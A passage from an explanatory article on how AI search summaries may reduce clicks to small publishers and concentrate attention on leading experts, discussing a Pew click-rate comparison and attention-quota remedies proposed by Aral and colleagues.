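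AI search might also reduce the number of pages about less-known people. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary and in 15% when they didn't. The summaries may not have caused this difference, since they may appear mostly for questions that need no further reading. But if small publishers do lose readers, some will close, and a local newspaper may be the only publication that writes about someone like a rural electrician.

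A search company could slow the feedback by reserving some attention for less visible experts. If it split a fifth of attention equally between the two experts and let the rest follow the squared rule, the leader's share would settle at about 89% instead of approaching 100%. To close the gap, it would have to split at least half equally. Aral and colleagues propose quotas for diversity among reliable sources. Limiting the quotas to reliable sources matters because adding the experts who were right 55% of the time made the advice worse. The company would therefore need to identify reliable experts without relying on how many pages mention them.
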